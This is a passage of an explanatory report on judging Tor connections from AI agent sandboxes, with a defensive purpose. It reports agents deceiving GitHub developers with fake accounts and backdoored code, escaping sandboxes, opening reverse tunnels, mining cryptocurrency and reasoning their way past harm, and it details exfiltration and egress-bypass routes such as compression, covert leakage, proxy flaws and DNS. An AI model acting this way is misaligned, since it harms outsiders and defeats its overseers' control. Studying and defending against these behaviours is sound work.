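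Tor removed the limit in 2022 with a version that adjusts the amount of data in transit to what the path can carry, as Tor developer mikeperry (2022) explains in *Congestion Control Arrives in Tor 0.4.7-stable!*. He put the network's utilization at roughly 25 percent, which left spare capacity. Conflux, which came a year later, can add the speed of a second circuit. According to *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (2026), Tor uses two circuits by default if the client and the exit both support Conflux.

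No single figure describes Tor's speed today. The official chart on the Tor Project's *Performance* page shows test download speeds between the fourth and fifth mebibyte, which are a reasonable guide to fetching a large file from a website but not to an upload that lasts for days. Relay capacity gives a rough ceiling. On 1AEO's *contacts by bandwidth*, an unofficial statistics page, several large operators average between 74 and 313 Mbit/s per relay. All of a relay's clients share that capacity, so a steady 100 Mbit/s for one upload would be optimistic.

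| What the agent sends | Size | At 4 Mbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s | At 100 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A credential | 4 KB | Under a second | Under a second | Under a second |
| A 9-billion-parameter model | 9 GB | 5 hours | 2 hours | 12 minutes |
| The larger Qwen model that Air and colleagues used | 119 GB | 2.8 days | 1.1 days | 2.6 hours |
| One trillion parameters | 1 TB | 23 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
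| Three trillion parameters | 3 TB | 69 days | 28 days | 2.8 days |

These times leave out Tor's overhead. With the cell sizes from the earlier worked example, a terabyte of weights would appear in the flow log as about 1.08 TB.

The rows for one and three trillion parameters are the best guide to the largest models, though developers rarely publish sizes. *text compression can help secure model weights*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates a frontier model's size at about 1 TB. One commenter suggests that 1 to 10 TB is more realistic, based on Elon Musk's figure of three trillion parameters for Grok 4.

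Compression could shorten the transfer a lot. In *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, Brown and Mazeika report that an attacker who doesn't need to run the weights in compressed form could shrink them by a factor of up to 16 with little loss. A terabyte would become about 63 GB, which would take 14 hours to send at 10 Mbit/s. The saving would be smaller if the weights were already in a compact format.

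Nine days is also a long time for a sandbox to exist. The run that set off AISI's alert has a timeline of 34.5 hours, in which a steady 10 Mbit/s would carry about 155 GB. Using conflux to split the upload between two guards wouldn't hide it either. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* notes that a local observer still gets just as much data, because it sees the client's whole link. An operator in that position can add up the bytes going to both guards.

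#### Size as a defense

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that model weights might be easier to protect than emails or source code because they are so large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) recommends enforcing a limit on outbound data in hardware, so that it holds even if nobody detects the attempted theft. Anthropic already limits outbound traffic for this purpose, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

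An upload limit is hard to set for a company that serves many users. The LessWrong post estimates that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day, so a limit high enough to allow that much text could also let 1 TB of model weights out in a day. A sandbox usually sends far less. At 2.7 GB a day, sending 1 TB would take about a year, or about 23 days with 16-fold compression. An agent that fixes bugs might never reach that limit. The operator would have to apply it to the combined traffic of all the agent's sandboxes, since 100 sandboxes could otherwise each send a hundredth of the weights.

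### Copies that need almost no upload

None of this helps against a stolen credential. A 4 KB key file fits into nine Tor cells, and an idle client sends hundreds of padding cells an hour, so the byte count can't show whether a client sent the key. If the key opens a server that holds the weights, the large transfer may later start from a different machine.

Small secrets can also leave without any unusual connection. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) studies how to detect data hidden in a model's normal responses. Some of the attacks it tested leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token (a short piece of text, often part of a word), and the detector didn't catch them within 250 responses. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 8,500, which could easily fit in 250 responses.

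An agent could also copy only its instructions. OpenClaw, a program for running personal agents, keeps an agent's personality and operating rules in a few text files. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack in which text spreads by itself from one OpenClaw agent to another. If an agent copied its instruction files to a second machine, along with a key for calling the same hosted model, the copy would behave much like the original. By the definitions above, this is neither self-exfiltration nor a complete replica, because the weights never move. The copy also depends on the model's provider, which can shut it down by canceling the key. Calls from a Tor exit might even draw attention to the copy, since some security products flag them.

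An agent can replicate an openly published model without uploading its weights from the sandbox. In most of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent copied the weights directly to the new machine. In a smaller number, it worked out, without anyone suggesting it, that the model was available on Hugging Face and downloaded it to the new machine from there. Claude Opus 4.6 did this most often. With this method, the first machine sends only a few kilobytes of text commands, so an operator watching for a large upload would miss the replication.

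### What the replication tests measured

AISI's benchmark for these abilities, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, including tasks such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. The best scores in the four areas were 80 percent for obtaining weights, 84 percent for obtaining computing power, 46 percent for replicating onto it and 70 percent for persisting there.

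A real attempt would have to get through all four. If one model had all the top scores, and its chances at each stage were independent, it would succeed about 22 percent of the time:

$$0.80 \times 0.84 \times 0.46 \times 0.70 \approx 0.22$$

Even that is too high for the real world, because the tasks are simplified and nobody is trying to stop the agent. As of December 2025, AISI considered models unlikely to succeed outside controlled environments and had not seen one try to replicate spontaneously.

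*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes a test that did combine the steps, on a cluster managed with Kubernetes, a system for running many containers. The agent managed a service and was told to keep it available, while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. To succeed, the agent had to notice this and start a separate deployment that the process would not shut down. The best of 21 model variants, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded in 70 percent of runs, and 14 variants never did. Many just kept adding copies to the shrinking deployment. The test took place inside one cluster, where a short command starts a new copy, so it provides little evidence about moving weights across the internet.

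Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published a harder test in May 2026. They prompted the agent to break into a server running a vulnerable website, find login details there, and install a working copy of a model. They counted an attempt as successful only if the copy answered requests.

| Model controlling the agent | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
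| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 29 (81%) |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 12 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 16 (33%) |

The percentages leave out refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs. But the trend is steep, since Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 were released only nine months apart. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to three others, in the United States, Finland and India, with each new copy attacking the next machine. The chain started from a single prompt and took 2 hours and 41 minutes.

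The targets were easy because each had one known type of flaw, no defenses, and a graphics processor powerful enough to run the model, and the prompt named the server to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers on the real internet would be the main obstacle. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted from The Guardian in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, expects even moderate monitoring to make the results less frightening, because sending 100 GB to every new machine is so conspicuous. The researchers reply in effect that AI companies move files of that size all the time. Both can be right, since a 100 GB upload would be routine on a training cluster but very odd in a sandbox for fixing bugs.

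Smaller models would weaken O'Reilly's argument. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), researchers released a worm into an isolated virtual network. The worm used a model small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Individual break-ins often failed, but other copies kept trying until one succeeded. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), Zhou and Freeman tested cheap devices such as Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expect small models to catch up by the end of 2026.

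Critics object that these experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). Devices that depend on a model elsewhere have to keep contacting it, which gives defenders a connection to look for and a single place to shut down. A replicator that carried its own model would have neither weakness, though Zhou and Freeman estimate that it might need days to double in number.

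As far as the published descriptions show, none of these tests measured whether an agent used Tor or any other anonymity network. Such use isn't among the four areas of RepliBench, the four milestones of the Kubernetes test or the eight milestones that Air and colleagues tracked, from finding the website to getting an answer from the copy. Air and colleagues' agents sent the weights over SSH, a standard protocol for controlling remote machines, or downloaded them from Hugging Face. They had little reason to use a slower anonymity network, because nobody in the experiment was trying to find the copies.

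## What a Tor connection does and does not show about an agent's purpose

Nobody has measured how often an agent that was copying itself would use Tor, so an operator with a Tor alert has to reason from the connection to the agent's purpose. The most alarming line of reasoning has four premises:

1. The agent used Tor.
2. The point of Tor is to hide.
3. An agent that hides must know that it is acting outside its permitted scope.
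4. An agent that knowingly leaves its scope, and hides the fact, is trying to escape or copy itself.

Any of these can be false even when the alert is correct.

### From anonymity to intent

The process log or the transcript usually settles whether the agent used Tor or merely installed it.

A Tor connection does not show whom an agent wants to hide from. An agent that uses Tor only to show a website a different address also hides its destination from its operator, and the traffic would look the same if hiding the destination were the goal. Similarly, someone who uses a VPN to watch foreign television hides their viewing from their internet provider, but that is rarely why they bought the VPN.

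Hiding is also poor evidence that an agent knows it is out of scope. Companies hire penetration testers to attack their systems and find weaknesses, and these testers often hide from the company's defenders with permission. An agent in a cyber evaluation has a similar job. In July, AISI had not told its agents to leave the open internet alone, so an agent could have used Tor without breaking any instruction it had received. Acting openly doesn't show that an agent is within scope either. The agent that posted its GitHub access token for others to use was far outside its scope, and it did this in public.

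The weakest step is inferring that an agent is trying to escape because it is hiding something. It could be hiding that it is cheating on a test, faking a product review or getting around a spending limit. None of these requires it to leave the sandbox or copy its weights.

### Rival explanations

Each explanation for a Tor connection predicts something else that the operator should be able to find.

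| Explanation | What the agent gets from Tor | What else the operator should find |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a website's block | A different address | Refused requests to that site, and a switch to another proxy if Tor fails |
| Imitating an attacker in a cyber task | A source the target can't trace | Other attackers' habits, aimed at the target |
| Following a tutorial | Possibly nothing | A page with the same commands, read shortly before |
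| Obeying injected instructions | Whatever the person who wrote them wants | An order in a web page or file, unrelated to the task |
| Hiding from the operator | A hidden destination | Deleted logs, or a false account of the run |
| Self-exfiltration | A hidden place for the copy | Access to the weights and a computer to receive them |

The July run fits the first explanation well. AISI attributes the Tor use to GitHub's network restrictions, and the agent reportedly switched to a SOCKS proxy when Tor didn't help. An agent trying mainly to hide its GitHub connections from AISI would have had little reason to choose a proxy that leaves the destination's name readable.

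It also fits the second explanation. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the hidden program in the pull request checked where it was running so it would stay inactive during GitHub's automated checks. The agent also signed one bug report in Danish to win over a Danish-speaking maintainer, according to Thubron's *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. A human attacker might use the same tricks, and they were meant to fool people on GitHub, not at AISI. Both explanations can be true here, because the agent needed fake accounts to carry out the attack.

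An agent that isn't seeking anonymity may still connect to Tor because it is following a tutorial. A guide to collecting web pages, for example, may include Tor in its setup steps, and an agent may run every command in the guide. The operator can check for this by searching the pages the agent read for the commands it later ran.

When an agent connects to Tor because of injected instructions, the purpose behind the connection is someone else's. The July agent wrote such instructions itself, in a GitHub issue addressed to three coding assistants (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor). If another company's assistant had obeyed them, that company might have found strange traffic in its logs that revealed nothing about its own agent's aims. If the company had then stopped the agent but ignored the GitHub issue, it would probably have faced the same problem in the next run.

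### How much one alert is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence favors one explanation over another. It is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 1 percent of an operator's runs involve attempted self-exfiltration. Half of those runs use Tor, compared with 5 percent of the others, so Tor is ten times likelier under self-exfiltration. Write *E* for self-exfiltration and *T* for a Tor connection. Then the odds after the alert are

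$$\frac{P(E \mid T)}{P(\neg E \mid T)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\neg E)} \times \frac{P(T \mid E)}{P(T \mid \neg E)} = \frac{1}{99} \times 10 = \frac{10}{99}$$

That is a probability of 10 in 109, or about 9 percent. Out of 1,000 runs, 10 involve self-exfiltration, and 5 of those use Tor. About 50 of the other 990 also use Tor, so the operator gets about 55 alerts, 5 of which come from self-exfiltration.

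An alert that raises the probability from 1 to 9 percent is well worth investigating, but there is still a 91 percent chance that the agent was doing something else. The 9 percent figure also depends heavily on the inputs.

| Invented setting | Self-exfiltration before the alert | Tor use with self-exfiltration | Tor use without it | Self-exfiltration after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
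| The same, but self-exfiltration is rarer | 0.01% | 50% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Cyber tasks in which many agents get blocked by websites | 1% | 50% | 25% | 2% |
| Bug fixing, where almost no agent needs Tor | 0.01% | 50% | 0.1% | 5% |

A starting probability of 1 percent is probably much too high for ordinary runs, since AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication by December 2025. In the last row, the likelihood ratio is 500 because a Tor connection from a bug-fixing agent has few innocent explanations. Such a connection therefore deserves more attention than the low starting probability suggests.

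Operators can also overrate an alert by counting it twice. AISI described its July signal both as unusual data transfers and as data leaving through Tor, but these were the same traffic, so the second description adds almost nothing. An analyst who treated them as two separate clues, each with a ratio of 10, would multiply the ratios and get about 50 percent instead of 9.

#### What a quiet log is worth

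The July figures also give a rough estimate of how often runs without Tor contain unsanctioned actions. Such actions occurred in 10 of the 122 runs (8.2 percent), and published accounts connect only one of those ten to Tor. If no other run used Tor, 9 of the remaining 121 (7.4 percent) still contained unsanctioned actions. The absence of Tor therefore gave AISI almost no information about whether a run had stayed within its limits. The exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for other operators, because they come from a single evaluation in which the runs influenced one another.

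### Replaying the July attack

A transcript records what an agent did once. Researchers can restart the model from a chosen point to learn how often it would do the same thing, and vary what it knows to learn what would change its behavior. AISI and Anthropic each published such a study on 23 October 2026, after sharing and discussing their findings.

In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83 percent of replays from one point in the transcript, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 percent, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The replays started partway through the only one of Mythos 5's 43 original runs that produced the malicious pull request, so they included whatever mistakes the agent had already made. The 83 percent is therefore not the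 chance that Mythos 5 will attack an outside project in a given run.

Other models inherited the same mistakes and mostly didn't attack, so the situation alone doesn't explain the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI started their replays from the moment Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They generated the compaction summary that the model would normally receive at that point and replaced misleading words in it, such as "persona" and "sim", with neutral ones. They also wrote 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. They tested nine levels of this added information, from none to all 16 pieces, with 25 replays at each level. The model continued for up to 50 turns in each replay. A simulator without internet access made up the result of each command, so nothing reached the real GitHub.

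| Study and starting point | Information added | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the attack | None | Began it in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, before the attack | A warning that its actions could harm real people | Began it in 13% |
| Anthropic, attack under way | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic, attack under way | Explicit evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |
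| AISI, about to submit the code | 16 clarifications | Continued in 25 of 25 |
| AISI, about to submit the code | 16 clarifications and a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" | Continued in 3 of 25 |

The figures for Anthropic's warnings come from Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

Timing most likely explains why a warning cut attacks from 83 to 13 percent in Anthropic's study, while 16 clarifications had no visible effect in AISI's. The warning came before the attack, but the clarifications came after the agent had prepared its code. For attacks already under way, Anthropic's results are close to AISI's. If Mythos 5 stopped 5 percent of the time, AISI would see 25 continuations in a row about 28 percent of the time, because 0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28. This is only a rough check, since the two studies may not have counted "continuing" in the same way.

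After several steps, the agent treated the plan as already validated in its own progress notes, and later signs of harm made little difference. Anthropic calls this effect "momentum".

The last row of the table deserves more attention. Järviniemi and colleagues stress that 3 of 25 replays continued despite the prohibition, which is worrying. But the other 22 stopped, whereas none stopped when the model received only facts about the harm. A plain prohibition worked far better than evidence from which the model could have inferred that it should stop, and the agents had no such prohibition in July.

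#### What the agent was after

Both studies concluded that Mythos 5 was trying to finish its assigned task. Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own, according to Infobae. Järviniemi and colleagues consider the task the likely motive but acknowledge that motives are difficult to analyze. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion and AISI does not, so their agreement is some evidence for it. Two fully independent findings would be stronger evidence, because these teams studied the same transcript and exchanged results.

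In a broader test, AISI gave eight models 100 simulated cyber challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of its runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8 percent. Two of the eight never did.

When Mythos 5 held back from the attack in this test, it mostly cited practical obstacles. In one example, it dropped the plan because it could neither get a working email account nor pass GitHub's CAPTCHA. Later Anthropic models mostly reasoned that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. An agent held back only by practical obstacles has a reason to try anything that removes them, including Tor, even if it has no wish to escape.

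Later models also attacked less often, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell the two apart. Results also depend heavily on test design. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in only 0.3 percent of AISI's simulated runs but took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs in a different Anthropic test, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. An operator shouldn't use either figure as the starting probability for its own runs.

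### Whether Mythos 5 took the developers for real people

Whether the agent knew it was out of scope depends partly on how it understood its surroundings. In August, AISI called the evidence mixed, but some October headlines were more definite. Infobae's headline says the model knew it was harming a real person, and *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) implies that it disregarded a known harm.

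The agent may have honestly mistaken real people for simulated ones. It had been told to attack something, and its target really was a simulated network. Its original compaction summaries described real people as simulated, so each time the software shortened the conversation, an earlier guess came back as if it were an established fact. iTnews reports that the agent at one point concluded that GitHub was "genuinely real", but it still seems to have treated the developers as part of the exercise. These beliefs are compatible, since a real website can host fictional people.

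The replays are evidence against the attack being a simple mistake. Mythos 5 kept attacking after AISI had removed the misleading words and added the clarifications. Once the summary included about four clarifications, the model said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope, but its attack rate didn't change.

Mythos 5's arguments were also one-sided. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 clearly invalid reasons that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 pointed toward simulation. The most common was that his project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for an AI coding assistant. Mythos 5 took this to mean that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers have such a file. In some answers it cited the 2026 date as a sign of simulation, although the date was correct. It sometimes argued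 that no genuine exercise would authorize an attack on a stranger, so the stranger must be fictional.

AISI calls this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning reasoning that favors whichever conclusion lets the task continue. That fits the evidence better than an honest mistake or a settled intention to hurt someone. It would also explain why Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more and more often in replays where AISI asked after every turn, even though it had no new evidence.

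These results call for caution because the answers came from the model under study, and a model's answer to a question may not match whatever drives its actions during a task. The results also depended on the wording of the question. When AISI asked whether attacking would harm a real person, six of the seven models in its main comparison showed a gap between answer and behavior. When it asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three, including Mythos 5. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11 to 57 percent of attacking runs, depending on the model. In the rest, the agent may have failed to consider harm rather than recognized it and attacked anyway.

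The Tor connection can't settle this dispute, because the operator's log would contain the same connection to the same guard relay whatever the agent believed. Getting past the sign-up checks was one more puzzle if the agent believed that GitHub's developers were characters in an exercise, but if it believed they were real, it was evading a company's protection against abuse.

### The Hugging Face and ROME incidents

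Two other incidents went further than AISI's in some respects, and what made them alarming had little to do with anonymity networks.

#### Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in cyber evaluations at OpenAI, and an internal research model carried out most of the break-in. OpenAI reports that the agents communicated through unauthorized channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and got into other companies' systems. It does not list copying weights among their actions.

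Unlike AISI's agent, these agents escaped. According to Thubron, they used an unknown vulnerability to leave an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and the campaign lasted more than four days and compromised accounts on four other services. Even so, their escape doesn't show that they intended to replicate. They appear to have broken into another company because of a test they were taking. Thubron's explanation is that they wanted the benchmark's answers, while METR, which investigated the incident independently, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

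This seriously weakens the last premise of the alarming argument. An escape is much stronger evidence of self-exfiltration than a Tor connection is, and even an escape didn't turn out to involve it. But ruling out self-exfiltration doesn't show that an agent is harmless, because agents with no apparent interest in copying themselves did real damage to outsiders.

#### ROME

Alibaba's case arose while the company was training a model, ROME, to carry out tasks by running code and using tools. In their technical report, Alibaba's researchers write that the company's cloud firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. When they compared the times of the alerts with the training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with the agent's own tool calls.

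The agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address. Like the tunnelling services in the July incident, such a tunnel starts from the inside and lets someone outside send commands back in. The agent had also used the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency. No one had prompted it to do either.

A reverse SSH tunnel conceals less than Tor because it encrypts its contents but not the address at the other end. It could be more useful to a replicating agent, though. Such an agent would need remote access and money, and a training cluster is more likely than a test sandbox to have weights nearby. The explanation for AISI's agent also fits less well here, because mining wouldn't help a blocked agent finish a coding task.

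Even so, the researchers didn't report any copying of weights. They treated the behavior as a side effect of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many actions and training strengthens those that lead to rewards. This explanation is plausible but hard to check from outside. The case is stronger evidence than AISI's that an agent may acquire resources without being asked, and a Tor detector would have missed it.

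### Evidence for self-exfiltration, concealment and disregard of limits

An agent can exfiltrate itself, conceal its activity, or disregard its limits, and it can do any one of these without the other two. Each conclusion calls for different evidence. Self-exfiltration depends on where the weights went, concealment on whom the agent hid its activity from, and disregard of limits on whether it went beyond what its operator allowed. An investigator who asks only whether the agent "went rogue" will mix up the three.

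| Conclusion | Evidence that would raise its probability | Evidence that would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exfiltration | The agent opened the weight files or broke into the server that holds them; it obtained an outside computer able to run them; an upload matched their size | The weights were behind an API; far too little data left; the destination was a site that the task required |
| Concealment from the operator | The agent deleted logs, stopped a sensor or misreported what it had done; it used a bridge although public relays were reachable | It ran Tor openly in its logged commands, mentioned it in its report, or gave it up for a proxy that exposed the destination |
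| Concealment from outsiders | Fake identities, denials, or code that stays inactive when someone might be watching | The agent used its operator's account or said who it was working for |
| Disregard of limits | The agent broke a rule that it had received, or continued after a correction | The user had asked for the action; the instructions were unclear; the agent stopped when it recognized the problem |

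If the sandbox can't reach the weights and the agent never attacked the servers that hold them, the agent almost certainly has not copied them. The size of a transfer is weaker evidence, because the agent may have sent only a stolen credential.

A bridge is ambiguous evidence of an agent's purpose. In a sandbox with open internet access, a bridge hides no more from the website than a public relay would, so hiding from the operator becomes a more likely motive. If the operator already blocks public relays, the agent may be using the bridge just to get around the block, which is better evidence that it disregards the operator's restrictions than that it is trying to hide.

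There is strong evidence that AISI's agent disregarded its limits, but the written limits were incomplete. The challenge's list of excluded targets naturally didn't include two strangers who had nothing to do with the challenge. In a few replays, Mythos 5 argued that anyone missing from the list must be part of the exercise. The gap in the instructions explains only part of the behavior, because a reasonable human tester would have understood without a list that uninvolved people were off limits.

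The evidence that the agent concealed things from GitHub's users is also strong and doesn't depend on Tor. The agent invented people, denied an accurate accusation and removed evidence. The evidence that it hid from AISI is much weaker. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it tampered with AISI's logs, and its switch to a SOCKS proxy suggests that it wasn't trying to hide from AISI. It couldn't have exfiltrated itself because it had no access to its weights.

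In one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, an internal research model broke into a real company's system while treating it as part of an exercise. Later in the run, it worked out that the system had no connection to the exercise, and it stopped. The break-in was just as real as if the model had carried on, but stopping is evidence that the model doesn't disregard a limit once it recognizes one.

An operator can use replays to test why an agent connected to Tor. The published results from AISI and Anthropic concern attacks, not the decision to use Tor, but the same method would work. The operator restarts the run repeatedly from just before the agent installed Tor, using simulated websites. In half the replays, the site refuses the sandbox's address, as it did originally, and in the other half the sign-up works. If Tor appears in 20 of 25 replays with the block and in 1 of 25 without it, the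 agent was almost certainly using Tor to get around the block. If Tor appears equally often in both, the operator should look for another reason.

The test works only if the model treats the simulated website as real. In AISI's broader evaluation, 24 percent of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 89 percent of GPT-6 Astra's included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. With Astra, the operator might learn mostly how the model behaves when it treats its environment as fake.

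## Blocking, alerting or diverting to a decoy

Replays can help explain why an agent used Tor, but they take time, and the operator has to deal with the connection before they finish. The operator can block the connection at the gateway, alert a person who decides what to do, or divert the connection to a decoy, a simulated service that answers in place of the real one while the operator watches.

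Blocking is the fastest response and doesn't require anyone to know why the agent is using Tor. Alerting suits tasks in which Tor may be legitimate, because a person can read the transcript before deciding how to respond. A decoy lets the operator learn what the agent would have done next without exposing anyone outside the sandbox. These responses can be combined, and a blocked connection should still raise an alert, because an agent that tried Tor may try something else.

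### Official advice on Tor

In 2020 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, with contributions from the FBI, published *Defending Against Malicious Cyber Activity Originating from Tor*, which offers organisations three approaches. The strictest is to block all traffic to and from Tor's public entry and exit relays. A less strict approach is to study the organisation's Tor traffic over several months and then block only what looks unexpected. The blended approach is to block Tor for most services and allow it, with monitoring, for the few where people have a good reason to use it. The strictest approach also takes the least effort, which CISA rates as medium at most, compared with high for the blended approach.

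CISA's main reservation about blocking all Tor traffic is that it shuts out legitimate users, such as soldiers abroad who visit election websites through Tor. Few sandboxes have users like that, and the operator usually knows whether a task needs Tor, so blocking does much less harm in a sandbox than at an election office. Months of observation also make little sense in a sandbox that normally has no Tor traffic.

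Some of the technical advice also needs adapting. CISA suggests looking for traffic with exit relays, but a rule for outbound connections has to match guard relays, as CISA acknowledges in its blocking measures. It also lists six ports to monitor, but a Tor client normally opens four of them (9040, 9050, 9051 and 9150) on its own machine, so traffic on those ports would rarely reach a gateway.

The Australian government's firmer guidance, *Defending against the malicious use of the Tor network* (2020), describes traffic from Tor as "overwhelmingly malicious" in practice and favors blocking it. That judgment applies to traffic arriving from Tor, so it is weak evidence about why an agent would connect to Tor from inside a sandbox.

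CISA acknowledges that blocking known relays won't stop sophisticated attackers, who can use bridges, pluggable transports or VPNs, but it expects blocking to stop simpler malware that relies on Tor to contact its controllers. An AI agent may resemble both. It may start with ordinary Tor because the package manager installs it, then look for another route when Tor fails, as AISI's agent reportedly did.

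### A Tor blocklist and default-deny egress

A Tor blocklist refuses connections to listed relays and allows everything else, so the operator has to know every way out, including bridges that the Tor Project keeps secret. Default-deny egress allows connections only to destinations on an approved list, so the operator only has to know what the task needs.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* lists control of outbound traffic among its mandatory measures for coding agents. Without this control, a hijacked agent can send data to any site or give an outsider remote control of the machine.

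Approved lists are rarely complete, so agents will need exceptions. NVIDIA wants a person to approve each one separately, but warns that people get used to approving requests without reading them. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved about 93 percent of permission requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox that denies network access by default and lets the agent work freely inside it, which cut the number of requests by 84 percent. With fewer requests to read, a user is more likely to notice an unusual one.

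The rule also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scale from 0 to 4 for how strongly a sandbox enforces its limits. An environment variable that directs programs to a filtering proxy scores 1, because a program can ignore it and connect directly. A kernel rule that nobody can reverse once it applies scores 3. An operator that relies on the environment variable alone doesn't really have default-deny egress.

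#### When an approved service becomes the way out

Default-deny egress fails if the agent can use an approved service to reach something unapproved. In a case Anthropic describes, a file in a user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because it went to api.anthropic.com, which the product needs in order to work.

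Anthropic now treats approving a domain as permission to use every function on it. It fixed the problem by using a proxy that intercepts requests to its API and forwards only those carrying the sandbox's own session token.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from a sandbox that could reach only an approved package proxy, a server that fetches software from the internet for machines without internet access. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026), they exploited two previously unknown flaws in the proxy. One let them make the proxy fetch any web address. The other let an agent change its access token from read-only to administrator, because the proxy renewed tokens without checking their signatures. A flow log taken at the sandbox during the escape might have contained only connections to the proxy.

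GitLab recommends limiting the proxy's outbound connections to the package registries it serves. It also recommends blocking administrative functions that ordinary downloads never use and monitoring the proxy for unusual traffic. Limiting outbound connections would probably have helped most, because the agents could then have reached only the registries through the proxy.

Even that leaves a gap, because registries accept uploads. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour. CoSAI, an industry group for AI security, says more generally that a sandbox limits which resources an agent can reach, but not what the agent may do there. To allow downloads but refuse uploads, an operator needs a proxy that reads the requests.

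The DNS resolver is another approved service, and it is easy to overlook. A sandbox that can look up any name can send information out in the names, because the query travels to a server run by the domain's owner. Green (2026) recounts in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model in September after an agent used DNS to reach an outside chatbot. The resolver in a default-deny sandbox should therefore answer only for approved names.

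The following comparison assumes that each rule works as intended. The last column is inferred from how such proxies work.

| Route out of the sandbox | Tor blocklist | Default-deny egress | Default-deny egress with a proxy that reads requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Tor guard | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Tor bridge, VPN or SOCKS proxy | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| meek through an approved CDN | Allowed | Allowed | Probably blocked |
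| Upload to a stranger's account on an approved service | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked if the proxy checks the account |
| Unknown flaw in an approved package proxy | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the flaw |
| Data hidden in DNS queries | Allowed | Blocked only if the resolver is restricted | Blocked only if the resolver is restricted |

### Handling an alert

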